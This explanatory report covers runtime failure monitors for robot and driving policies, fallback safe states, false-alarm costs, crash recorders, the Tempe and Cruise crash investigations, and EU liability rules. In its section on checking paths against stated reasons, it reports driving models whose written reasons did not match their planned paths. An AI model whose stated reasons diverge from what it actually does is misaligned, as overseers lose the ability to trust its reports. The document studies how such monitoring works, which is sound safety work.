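An engineer can replay the van's decision with other sentences only after the boy is hurt. A runtime monitor watches a machine while it moves, and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback, such as a stop, when something seems to be going wrong. It helps only if the alarm comes in time to act, few alarms are false, and the fallback is safer than carrying on.

### Stopping is also an action

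Someone has to choose a safe state for each situation in advance, as China's standard does for failures in driverless vehicles, because stopping can be dangerous. A car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway to avoid a crash may cause one. If a robot arm freezes while holding a pan of boiling water, somebody has to take the pan out of its gripper, and if the gripper opens when the power fails, the pan drops.

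A fallback that is usually safe can be the worst option in a particular case. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured in simulation how much recovery depends on the fallback. They restarted failed robot attempts from many saved moments and let the policy continue, either directly or after a fixed fallback routine in which the arm froze, let go of any object and backed off. Of 66 failures, 14 contained a moment from which continuing directly had at least an even chance of success. Running the routine first raised that number to 33. But when the researchers weakened the policy with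 noise, the routine reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. A maker should therefore test a monitor together with the fallback it triggers.

### How MIND gets from activity to a diagnosis

Most learned monitors output only a score. MIND, the method in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, also lists the internal features behind the score. In its main example, a robot arm has to put a black bowl on a plate, but the gripper closes short of the bowl. Someone watching can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. MIND works in six steps:

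1. **Features.** A sparse autoencoder splits the policy's activity into features, separately for each image patch, word and part of the coming action. Swann and colleagues had averaged over these positions, which MIND's developers think is one reason they found so few general features.
2. **Names.** The developers fix a list of concepts in advance. Some describe a state, such as "bowl grasped", and others a coming action, such as "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name if the concept is true at least 90 percent of the time when the feature is active. The name counts as reliable only if it passes the same test on new attempts.
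3. **Running record.** At each step, MIND stores five numbers per named feature: whether it is on, how much of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames it was on, and how often it has recently switched.
4. **Alarm score.** A weighted sum turns the record into one score, with weights fitted on successful and failed attempts. The alarm goes off when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.
5. **Responsible concepts.** MIND calculates how much each concept contributed to the score.
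6. **Written diagnosis.** A language model turns the record and the largest contributions into a short note. It doesn't receive the camera images.

The fifth step is exact because the score is a sum:

$$s_t - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j} - \bar{z}_j)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current score, $z_{t,j}$ is one number in the record and $w_j$ is its weight. The bars mark averages over successful attempts. Suppose "gripper closing next" has a weight of 2 and is normally on in 10 percent of frames, but has been on in 60 percent of recent frames. It adds 2 × (0.6 − 0.1), or 1.0, to the score. If "bowl grasped" has a weight of −1.5 and is normally on in 40 percent of frames, but has been on in none of the recent ones, it adds −1.5 × (0 − 0.4), or 0.6.

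In the bowl example, "gripper closing next" was on while "gripper near bowl" was off, so MIND reported an "early closure decision". If "gripper near bowl" had been on while the gripper was still too far away, a misjudged position would have been the more likely diagnosis.

That example is simplified to six features. In one recorded attempt at the task, the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30 percent of the evidence. Another 32 percent came from features that are on in every ordinary frame but had turned off, and an engineer could do little with that information.

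### How far to trust MIND

Researchers usually rate such monitors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. On π0.5 in simulation, MIND reached 0.991, and a similar monitor that used all the internal activity, without named features, reached 0.988. With 77 failures and 88 successes, this difference is too small to rank them. MIND raised false alarms on 3 percent of successful attempts and the other monitor on 6 percent, a difference of only about two attempts.

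In this test, restricting the monitor to named features reduced its accuracy little, if at all. But the 0.991 comes from a version that scores the record with decision trees instead of a weighted sum, so the exact split into concepts doesn't apply to it.

Elapsed time can also inflate such scores, because failed attempts in these simulations often run until the time limit. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that counting steps alone gave a perfect AUROC of 1. MIND doesn't receive the step count. On π0.5, its alarms came a median of 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 158 for a rule based only on elapsed time.

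On a real robot, AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.84 for most variants of MIND, and one variant scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Each task had only eight successful attempts, and an operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little of each failure to detect. On one task, the best variant caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm.

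The written diagnoses are much weaker than the alarms. They were right about the type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a mechanical rule applied to the same record was right in 16. The developers blame the list of concepts, which doesn't cover the task phases that separate one type of failure from another. A repair team could use a diagnosis to decide what to look at first, but shouldn't rely on it to identify the cause.

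Steering by strengthening a single named feature moved OpenVLA's arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movement concepts. On π0.5, strengthening the feature for one direction of movement reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 percent. Probes trained on labelled data also pointed the wrong way, so the developers attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions rather than to a wrong name. The name describes when the feature is active, which is enough for a monitor. But an engineer who strengthened a "move away" feature to protect a person might send the arm towards them.

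### Warnings that come too late

*SAFE* (2025) introduced a simpler monitor that many later studies use for comparison. The monitor is a small network trained on a VLA's internal activity during successful and failed attempts at several tasks. It outputs a single failure score but does not identify a cause. On simulated tasks that were not in its training data, the better version averaged an AUROC of 0.78. The monitor adds less than a millisecond of computing time per step.

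*SAFE* sets its alarm threshold with conformal prediction. Engineers collect the scores of successful attempts and place the threshold so that only a chosen share, say 5 percent, would cross it. The method guarantees roughly that rate of false alarms for new attempts that resemble the collected ones. In tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, a monitor modelled on SAFE with a 5 percent target raised false alarms in 26.5 percent of successful attempts.

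A high AUROC also doesn't show whether an alarm came in time. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, compared alarms with a "point of no return". They ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten long tasks, and about half the attempts failed. In a held-out group of failures, they restarted the policy about four times from each saved moment. The point of no return is the moment after which almost none of these restarts succeeded. Before that point, their monitor's AUROC was 0.71.

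| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

None of these settings would suit a robot that works among people. The strictest one misses two-thirds of the failures that someone could still have prevented, and it interrupts one successful attempt in seven. The timings are rough, because four continuations per moment are few and a different policy or a person might have rescued the attempt later. MIND's developers measured delay only from the start of the failure, so their 10-step delay doesn't show whether the robot could still have recovered.

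Monitors can also go out of date. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real robot arms. A monitor fitted on one task had an AUROC of 0.62 on that task. After an unannounced switch to another task and a new version of the policy, the AUROC fell to 0.536. Refitting the monitor's last layer after every attempt, using only whether the attempt had succeeded, raised it to 0.656.

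Refitting would be harder to arrange for the van. The monitor would need a record of how each trip went, and a school bus without cameras can't record violations. Approval is another obstacle, because a monitor refitted after every trip might count as a new version each time.

### Checking the path against the stated reason

A driving model that writes out its reasons can also be checked by comparing that text with its planned path. If the model writes "stop for the pedestrian" but plans for the van to speed up, something is wrong, even if nobody knows whether the text influenced the path.

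In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) built such a monitor for Alpamayo-1.5. They first had people judge 150 stated reasons. A third were unreliable, mostly because they cited something the camera images didn't support. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a path that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre.

The monitor gives the text and the path to a language model, which judges whether they match. At first, the judge received only the car's positions relative to its initial heading, and it mistook curves in the road for changes of direction. In one scene, a car that nudged left ended 6.58 metres to the right because the road bent right. Relative to the middle of its lane, it had moved about 1.5 metres to the left. When the judge also received positions relative to the lane, the best version caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms on the 74 matching pairs.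 This supports the suspicion that the chance-level result for Alpamayo's "left" and "right" came partly from measuring endpoints.

Paths that didn't match the text were unsafe more often (7 of 26) than paths that did (2 of 74). The best version flagged all 7 unsafe mismatches, but also 18 of the 91 safe paths. It couldn't be expected to catch the other two unsafe paths, because they did what the text described. It also relied on people to remove the unreliable reasons beforehand, which nobody can do in a moving car.

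Speed is another problem. Alpamayo makes a new plan ten times a second. One judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, typically took 3.75 seconds, during which a van at 50 km/h travels 52 metres. A faster judge took a tenth of a second but flagged 38 safe paths. Yu and colleagues also tried raising an alarm only after two mismatches in a row. With one judge, this raised the share of correct alarms from 58 to 88 percent but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88 to 60 percent.

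### Thirty false alarms for every real one

Suppose a household robot fails in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, and its monitor is about as good as MIND was on π0.5 in simulation. It catches 99 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 3 percent of successful attempts. Over 100,000 attempts, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failed attempts | 99 | 1 |
| 99,900 successful attempts | 2,997 | 96,903 |

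Only 99 of the 3,096 alarms, or about 3 percent, are real. In the test, about 96 percent of the same monitor's alarms were real, because failures were much more common there, making up nearly half the attempts.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent. By the 3/n rule, a maker would need about 3,000 successful attempts without a false alarm to show a rate that low, and the MIND test had 88.

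If a company sent all these alarms to remote supervisors and each check took two minutes, the supervisors would spend 103 hours finding 99 failures. People who see thirty false alarms for every real one also tend to start dismissing alarms, a problem known in hospitals as alarm fatigue. People can make mistakes even when they have only one question to answer, as the remote assistant in Michigan did with the Austin school bus.

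Supervisors are also too slow to respond to many failures, such as the spilled water in HomeSafe-Bench, so the machine has to enter a safe state by itself. The supervisor can then decide whether it may continue. But then each of the 2,997 false alarms causes an unnecessary stop.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many unnecessary stops are worth accepting. If $p$ is the share of attempts that fail, stopping pays as long as the false-alarm rate stays below

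$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{average saving per failure}}{\text{extra cost of a false alarm}}$$

The average saving counts missed failures as zero. In the main tests, 11 to 14 percent of attempts failed, and each alarm meant resetting the scene and starting again. Even a monitor that recognised every failure immediately would produce no net saving if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0 to 3.3 percent of successful attempts. If only one attempt in 1,000 failed, and the saving from each correct alarm and the loss from each false one stayed the same, the limit would be about 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000. No real monitor in the main tests was shown to produce a net saving over never intervening.

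This calculation includes only time and resets. If preventing one failure is worth 100 unnecessary stops, the limit for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 rises to about 10 percent, and the monitor in the example is well worth having. For a robot that might scald someone, 100 seems low. But the company pays for the stops while other people suffer most of the injuries, so an authority should ask what value the company used.

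### Rules that don't depend on the policy

A rule-based safety layer compares each movement the policy proposes with a fixed limit, such as a maximum speed, a maximum force or the minimum distance set by RSS, and blocks or replaces any that violate it. The layer doesn't predict failures, and engineers can verify it without knowing anything about the policy.

Suppose the van can stop before the nearest obstacle. The layer permits a movement only if the van could still do so afterwards, and otherwise brakes. If the obstacle doesn't move towards the van, the van can always stop in time, whatever the policy proposes. The proof also assumes that the sensors detect the obstacle and the brakes work as expected, but engineers can test both separately.

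Such a layer might have prevented the boy's injury. The van had slowed almost to a halt, so a rule against speeding up towards anything less than five metres ahead would have kept it from speeding up again. The layer would have needed only to detect an obstacle, not to recognise a child or find out why the policy proposed to speed up. This is good evidence that a machine can be safe enough without anyone understanding its network.

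The rule is more restrictive when a child is still hidden. A van travelling at 10 m/s needs 11 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s² and the check runs every tenth of a second. If a child could step out three metres ahead, the van would have to pass the parked cars at no more than 5 m/s, or 18 km/h. A maker might find that too slow for a delivery round.

A rule that is easy to verify can still be a poor alarm. Yu and colleagues tested one that raised an alarm whenever another road user was within the area the car could reach in two seconds. It flagged 4 of the 9 unsafe paths and 33 of the 91 safe ones. Their best monitor flagged more of the unsafe paths and fewer of the safe ones. They describe the rule as a simple reference point, and one that accounted for the other road user's movement would probably do better.

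Simple physical limits don't cover many failures, such as putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove or driving past a school bus in the oncoming lane. To catch these, the machine needs learned perception or a learned monitor. In the EU, using either for a safety function in a robot requires an outside assessor, which a conventional force limit generally doesn't.

A maker can use rules to stop the machine and a learned monitor to trigger less drastic responses. Yu and colleagues found that at their monitor's strictest setting, 77 to 88 percent of alarms were correct, depending on the judge, but the monitor caught only 27 to 42 percent of mismatches. At its most lenient setting, it caught at least 88 percent, but most of its alarms were false. They suggest the strict setting for disruptive responses, such as a fallback manoeuvre, and the lenient one for minor responses, such as saving the plan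 for later review.

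## Recording and reconstructing an accident

After the van hits the boy, an investigator has to work from whatever the van and its surroundings recorded. She would roughly follow these steps:

1. Secure the data. She disconnects the van so that it can't overwrite its memory or install an update, and makes a copy with a checksum, a short code that reveals later changes. She also asks the company for the exact software release and any messages to remote assistants.
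2. Establish what happened, if possible from sources outside the driving software, such as a doorbell camera, tyre marks and the brake system's own memory.
3. Establish what the system perceived, predicted and planned at each moment.
4. Replay the recorded sensor data through the same software and check that the van makes the same movement.
5. Change one thing at a time, such as the boy's height, and replay the scene again.
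6. Name the cause only as precisely as the evidence allows. She may be able to prove that the van sped up towards a child it had detected, but not why the network preferred to speed up.

Two well-documented accidents show how much of this depends on the design of the software and how much on the company's honesty.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system and an operator who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The system was modular, so its log contained a label and a predicted path for each object. Uber gave the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) the data and a playback, which investigators used to determine how the software had classified Herzberg and where it had predicted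 she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
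| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its type, such as staying in lane. Each time an object's label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. As Herzberg walked towards the SUV's lane, the software repeatedly changed her label and treated her as a new object each time.

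When the software finally detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Uber expected the operator to react, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and it was designed to slow only gradually in that case. The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

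Investigators can also use the log to estimate which failure mattered most. Based on the logged speeds, the SUV was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the collision, travelling at 19.9 m/s. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. Reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds and 25.6 metres, and stopping from the remaining 15 m/s would have taken another 16.2 metres. A correct prediction at that moment would therefore have left the SUV enough room to stop, in about 42 metres.

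With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the SUV was about 22 metres from her. Police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres if the brakes respond instantly. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the SUV might still have hit her, but much more slowly. Both the prediction and the withheld braking contributed to her death.

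The log shows that the predictions kept resetting, but investigators also needed a description of the software's design to learn that each new label erased the earlier positions. The log doesn't show why the software labelled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, but the NTSB could name a fixable cause without examining how the classifier reached its labels. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes.

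If a single end-to-end network had driven the SUV, the same crash could have left a much less useful log. Investigators would have had the sensor data and a planned path that continued straight ahead. They could have shown that the plan responded too late, but not whether the network had failed to detect Herzberg or had detected her and predicted that she would stay in the next lane, and these failures might need different repairs.

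Some of the most important findings concerned the operator and Uber's oversight, not the driving software. The operator told investigators that she had been interacting with the tablet that controlled the system. The tablet's log showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes before the crash, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television program. Cabin video showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB also found that Uber could check on its operators afterwards but rarely did.

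Investigators checked Uber's data on the SUV's speed and movement against Volvo's separate recorders, and the two were consistent. They could not check the labels and predicted paths this way, because only Uber's system had recorded them.

### San Francisco, 2023

In the Cruise accident described earlier, a driverless car hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her while pulling over. Koopman (2024) analyses two documents that Cruise commissioned and later made public. One is a 109-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on who knew what and told whom. The other is an 86-page technical root-cause analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, published with redactions.

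Exponent found that the Cruise robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before another car hit her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The robotaxi also detected that collision, and slowed slightly just before hitting her itself. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the robotaxi then failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position, so it drove on instead of making an emergency stop.

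As in Tempe, engineers needed readable outputs to find these errors. Video alone would have shown the car moving off, but not that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Without that information, Cruise might have tried to make its cars better at detecting pedestrians in the road, which this car had done correctly up to the first collision.

Establishing that the car dragged her did not require such outputs. By the next morning, Cruise's leadership and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise planned to disclose it by playing the full video to regulators. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that the video lasted 45 seconds and that only part of it was sent, which the law firm's report attributed to internet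 problems.

On October 24, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise's statement, one reason was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. The law firm did not interview regulators, so its report mainly gives Cruise's account of the meetings. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false crash report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

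| Finding | Did it need readable outputs from the driving software? | What else did it need? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact | Yes | Uber's cooperation |
| Each change of label erased her earlier positions | Yes | A description of the software's design |
| The Uber operator was looking down | No | Cabin video |
| Cruise's software mistook the collision for a side impact | Yes | Cruise's cooperation |
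| The Cruise car dragged the woman | No | The full video |
| Regulators did not hear about the dragging at the meeting | No | Honest accounts from the people present |

Better interpretability tools would not have helped with the last two findings, because anyone who saw the full video could understand it. In the van's case, the investigator should therefore get the files before the company presents its account of them.

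### What the UN recorder keeps

Ordinary crash recorders in cars typically save data only when an impact is severe enough to deploy an airbag, and hitting a nine-year-old may not deploy one. The UN rules instead require a recorder for automated driving, called a DSSAD. It is also meant to record collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, according to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a summary of advice to the British government on the draft rules.

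The recorder stores a timestamped list of events, such as when the automated system took control, detected a collision or a serious fault, or began a fallback manoeuvre. It also stores more detailed data from around the time of a trigger such as a collision. These data include the vehicle's movement and sensor information, according to the summary of GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*.

GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists a February 2026 proposal on "detected objects" from the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. In April, a correction to the draft regulation made images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The drafters amended the recording specifications again before the June vote.

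The investigator could answer many questions from these data. The images would probably show the boy stepping out and the van slowing and speeding up again, and the event list would show whether the automated system was driving. If the van's software was modular, a list of detected objects might show how it had labelled the boy, but end-to-end software might not produce such a list.

Chen and Hynd expect the detailed data to show what happened and how the ADS responded, but the data don't necessarily show why it responded that way. Neither their description nor the summary of the guidance mentions storing a network's internal activity or all of the sensor output.

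The descriptions don't mention the software version either. The new recorder may well identify it, since the UN's earlier rules for automated lane keeping require the version to be identified for each recorded event. But a version number is useful only if the company has kept a working copy of that version.

A collision triggers the detailed recording, so a van that illegally passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone does not trigger it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an additional trigger based on time to collision, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. This would record near misses, but it could still fail to record a van that passes a bus when no child is in its way.

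### How much data is too much?

A model such as π0.5 gives a rough idea of how much space internal activity would take. Suppose it processes 768 image patches and 32 words at each step. Each of its 18 language-model layers produces 2,048 numbers per position, and each number takes two bytes:

$$800 \times 2{,}048 \times 18 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 59 \text{ MB per step}$$

At ten steps a second, that is about 590 MB a second, or 17 terabytes over an eight-hour shift, which is impractical for every van in a fleet. The van could instead keep overwriting a short buffer and save it only after a trigger. A 14-second buffer, as long as the UN recorder keeps images, would take about 8.3 GB. Including the part of the model that generates movements would take somewhat more. A model with twice as many layers and twice as many numbers in each layer would need four times the space.

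The investigator may not need most of the recorded activity, because she can recalculate it from the model's inputs. Three colour images of 224 by 224 pixels take about 0.45 MB uncompressed, while the activity they produce takes 59 MB. Fourteen seconds of these images would fit into 63 MB. A car with ten high-definition cameras would need about 9 GB uncompressed for the same period, which is still manageable if the car saves only the seconds around a trigger.

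The industry group CLEPA warns in *Shaping the standard* that requiring excessive or non-essential data would raise cloud storage costs, overcomplicate vehicle designs and create compliance bottlenecks for suppliers. This is a good argument against recording everything all the time, but a weaker one against keeping a short buffer. The van would still need memory fast enough to fill the buffer without slowing the driving software.

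In comments to NHTSA on the draft global rules, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US carmakers' group, warns that manufacturers could face an "unprecedented legal burden". It says that safety cases, company procedures, incident reports and recorder data together create an extensive evidentiary record, which would be exposed to broad US civil discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other. The group wants protection for trade secrets and safeguards against internal safety analyses being used as admissions in court.

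Trade secrets and the privacy of people in the images deserve protection. But the chance that the boy's parents will use the data against the company is a poor reason not to record it. A better rule could limit who sees the data and for what purpose.

### Why a replay can mislead

A replay that looks like a repeat of the accident can differ from it in important ways. π0.5 starts each movement from random numbers, and a driving model that writes out its reasons may choose its words partly at random. Without the original random values, an investigator might see the van speed up in 12 of 100 replays and stop in the rest, even if the accident happened exactly as the recording shows.

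If the van speeds up in only 7 of 100 replays after she makes the boy taller, the drop from 12 could easily be due to chance. Using the same random values for both versions of the scene makes the comparison more precise. The original values only show what happened, so she should also try many others to see how likely it was. Even with identical random values, a different computer chip can round numbers slightly differently, and these small differences can grow over several seconds.

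The software may also have changed since the accident. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is useful evidence about the repair, although the developers already knew what scene the software had to handle. It doesn't show which of Uber's changes were necessary. To find out, engineers would have to undo them one at a time.

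Missing or idealised sensor data can make a system seem to perform better in a replay than it would have in the accident. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off. In the simulation, the SUV avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at below 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed that the sensors were ideal and that she walked in a straight line at constant speed. In the 17 cases, the SUV slowed enough for her to walk out of its way, so some of them might have ended in a collision if she had hesitated when she saw it.

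The last problem is that the recording lacks the camera images needed once the replayed van departs from the real van's path or timing. If it brakes earlier, its cameras should show the street from a different position, so a simulator has to generate those images and predict how the boy reacts. The investigator can therefore trust the first changed decision more than a simulated outcome several seconds later. If she removes a reflection from the wet road and the network immediately plans to brake, that is fairly direct evidence that the reflection mattered. A claim that the van would then have missed the boy by two metres depends much more on the simulator.

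She can check for some of these problems by first replaying the scene unchanged. If the planned paths don't match the recorded ones, she shouldn't use the replay to explain the accident until she knows why.

### A minimal record for later analysis

The methods described in earlier sections need data that an ordinary black box may not record. The following list is derived from those needs and is not an existing legal requirement. The sizes assume a model like π0.5 and the same 14 seconds.

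| What to keep | Why the investigator needs it | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| The images and other inputs exactly as the model received them | To recalculate its internal activity | 63 MB |
| Any internal memory the model already held when the recording began | To start the replay from the same state | Depends on the design |
| Random starting values | To reproduce the same movement | Well under 1 MB |
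| Planned paths, stated reasons, alarms and the final commands to the brakes and motor | To see which component chose the movement | A few MB at most |
| Average activity in each layer at each step | To check that the replay matches the original computation | 10 MB |
| Remote assistants' messages, with times | To identify human decisions | Well under 1 MB |
| The exact model and the software needed to run it, identified by a checksum | To run the replay at all | Several GB, once per release |

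The recorded inputs have to be exact because ordinary image compression discards details. The network could plan a different path from a compressed picture even if a person sees no difference. The average activity serves only as a check because averaging can hide the activity caused by a small, distant pedestrian.

The van would store everything except the last item, which the company could keep on its own servers or an independent body could hold as a sealed copy. An investigator could then run tests under supervision without taking the network away, which would address part of the industry's concern about trade secrets. The company would have to keep each release, along with suitable hardware or a tested replacement, for as long as someone might still investigate an accident involving that release.

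With this record, the investigator could apply probes, steering and counterfactual tests to the accident itself, even months later, using tools that didn't exist when the van was built.

The record may not show why the van sped up, because the network may have responded to many small influences that nobody can summarize in a sentence. The investigator might then be able to report only that the van detected the boy, that its unmodified software sped up in 93 of 100 replays, and that it stopped in all 100 when the street was dry. Those findings would still give the operator a reason to keep the rest of the fleet off wet residential streets.

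## Proving what went wrong in court

An investigator can simply report that the van sped up in 93 of 100 replays, but a court has to decide whether such findings prove a legal claim. To prove a claim, the person suing (the claimant) has to establish a set of separate facts, called its elements. In *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger argue that explanations meant for a lawsuit have to match those elements.

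### Where an opaque model gets in the way

If the boy's parents sue for negligence, they have to show that the company owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of injury. In a product-liability claim they have to prove a defect instead of a breach. In a criminal case, a prosecutor has to prove a wrongful act and a guilty mind, normally beyond reasonable doubt.

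| Element | What it means in the van's case | Does an opaque network get in the way? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Someone at the company was careless, for example by skipping tests with children | Not much. The evidence is in test plans and emails |
| Foreseeability | A careful company would have expected this kind of harm | Not much. Children step into roads, whatever the network makes of them |
| Defect | The van was less safe than the law requires | Yes, if the parents have to identify the fault. Less so if they can compare the van with a careful driver |
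| Causation | The breach or defect made the difference | Yes, often badly |
| Intent, knowledge or recklessness | A person meant the harm or knew of the risk | Only partly, because the law looks for this in people |

Causation is the hardest to prove because it requires comparing what happened with something that didn't. Suppose the company never tested the van with children in the rain. That may well be a breach, but the parents still have to show that such tests would have exposed the fault and that the company would then have fixed it. If nobody knows what the fault was, it is hard to say which test would have found it.

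### The EU directive on defective products

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes several of these elements easier to prove. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. A 1985 directive still governs older products. But a van from 2025 could come under the new rules if a software update substantially modifies it, because the van would then count as a new product from the day of the update.

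A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The preamble adds that a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, points out that many EU countries have had very limited disclosure rules until now. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, and the preamble mentions new documents that the maker compiles from evidence it already has. A court could therefore probably order a readable timeline of the van's sensor log. It is less clear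 whether the court could order the maker to run new experiments on the network, because the duty covers only evidence at the maker's disposal.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but adds presumptions, which the maker can try to rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- It presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. According to the preamble, a machine without a legally required logging function is one example.
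- It presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what the court is to presume is at least likely.

The last presumption matters most for learned policies. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and mentions claims that would require explaining an AI system's inner workings. The claimant doesn't have to explain which characteristics of the system make the proof hard.

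Freshfields, another law firm, objects that "likely" is a low bar and that courts may skip taking evidence by declaring a case too difficult. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Sweden similarly regards the presumptions as in practice reversing the burden of proof. Sweden's reading seems to go further than the text, which still requires the claimant to show a likelihood and states in its preamble that it avoids a reversal.

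A maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible while it controlled the product. If a driving test or a replay would have exposed the van's behaviour, the defect was discoverable, even if the network was too opaque for anyone to identify the mechanism. Better interpretability tools would narrow the defence further, because a maker could hardly call a defect undiscoverable if a published method finds it.

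EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law. As of June 2026, Jones Day counted only Hungary as having done so. Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia, Lithuania, Croatia, the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland and Sweden had published drafts. The directive lets countries withhold the undiscoverable-defect defence under certain conditions. Finland's draft withholds it, while Germany and Sweden plan to keep it.

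### A scalded hand, with and without an explanation

Suppose a woman in an EU country that has adopted the directive buys a household humanoid controlled by a VLA in 2027. While it pours her tea, hot water runs over her hand, and nobody else is in the room. She says she was reaching for the sugar, but the maker says she knocked the robot's arm.

She first presents her medical records and the robot's position after the accident, which should be enough to make her claim plausible. The maker then discloses the camera images, the joint positions, its test reports and its record of similar incidents. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. Because a scald is a typical result of a robot pouring badly, the court would probably also presume that the defect caused her injury. She might also argue that the accident was an obvious malfunction, though a court may not find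 it obvious if the maker's version could be true.

A usable explanation makes the case fairly simple. If replays show that the policy steers the arm towards any hand covering the cup, she can prove the defect directly. If they show that the policy was pouring correctly until something pushed the arm, the maker can defeat the claim. Without an explanation, the result depends on her other evidence that the robot is defective.

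| What really happened | Her other evidence | Likely result without an explanation | Who gains from opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy mistook her hand for the cup | Strong | She wins, because the maker can't rebut the presumption | Nobody |
| The policy mistook her hand for the cup | Weak | She loses, because she can't show that a defect is likely | The maker |
| She knocked the arm | Strong | She wins, because the maker can't show what happened | She does |
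| She knocked the arm | Weak | She loses | Nobody |

Strong evidence doesn't have to come from inside the network. Suppose the maker's records show that this model scalds people three times as often as comparable robots doing the same work. If $R$ is the ratio of the two rates, the share of scalds that a comparable robot would have avoided is

$$\frac{R-1}{R} = \frac{3-1}{3} \approx 67\%$$

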